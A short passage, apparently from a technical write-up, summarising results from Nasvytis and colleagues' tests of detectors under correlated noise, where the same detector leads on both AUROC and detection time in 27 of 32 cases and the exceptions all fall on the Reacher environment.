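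In Nasvytis and colleagues' tests with correlated noise, the same detector has the better AUROC and the shorter detection time in 27 of 32 cases. The five exceptions are all on Reacher, and in each the two detectors' detection times differ by fewer than ten steps. In four of them, both detectors take nearly the full 200 steps, so neither is much help to an operator.
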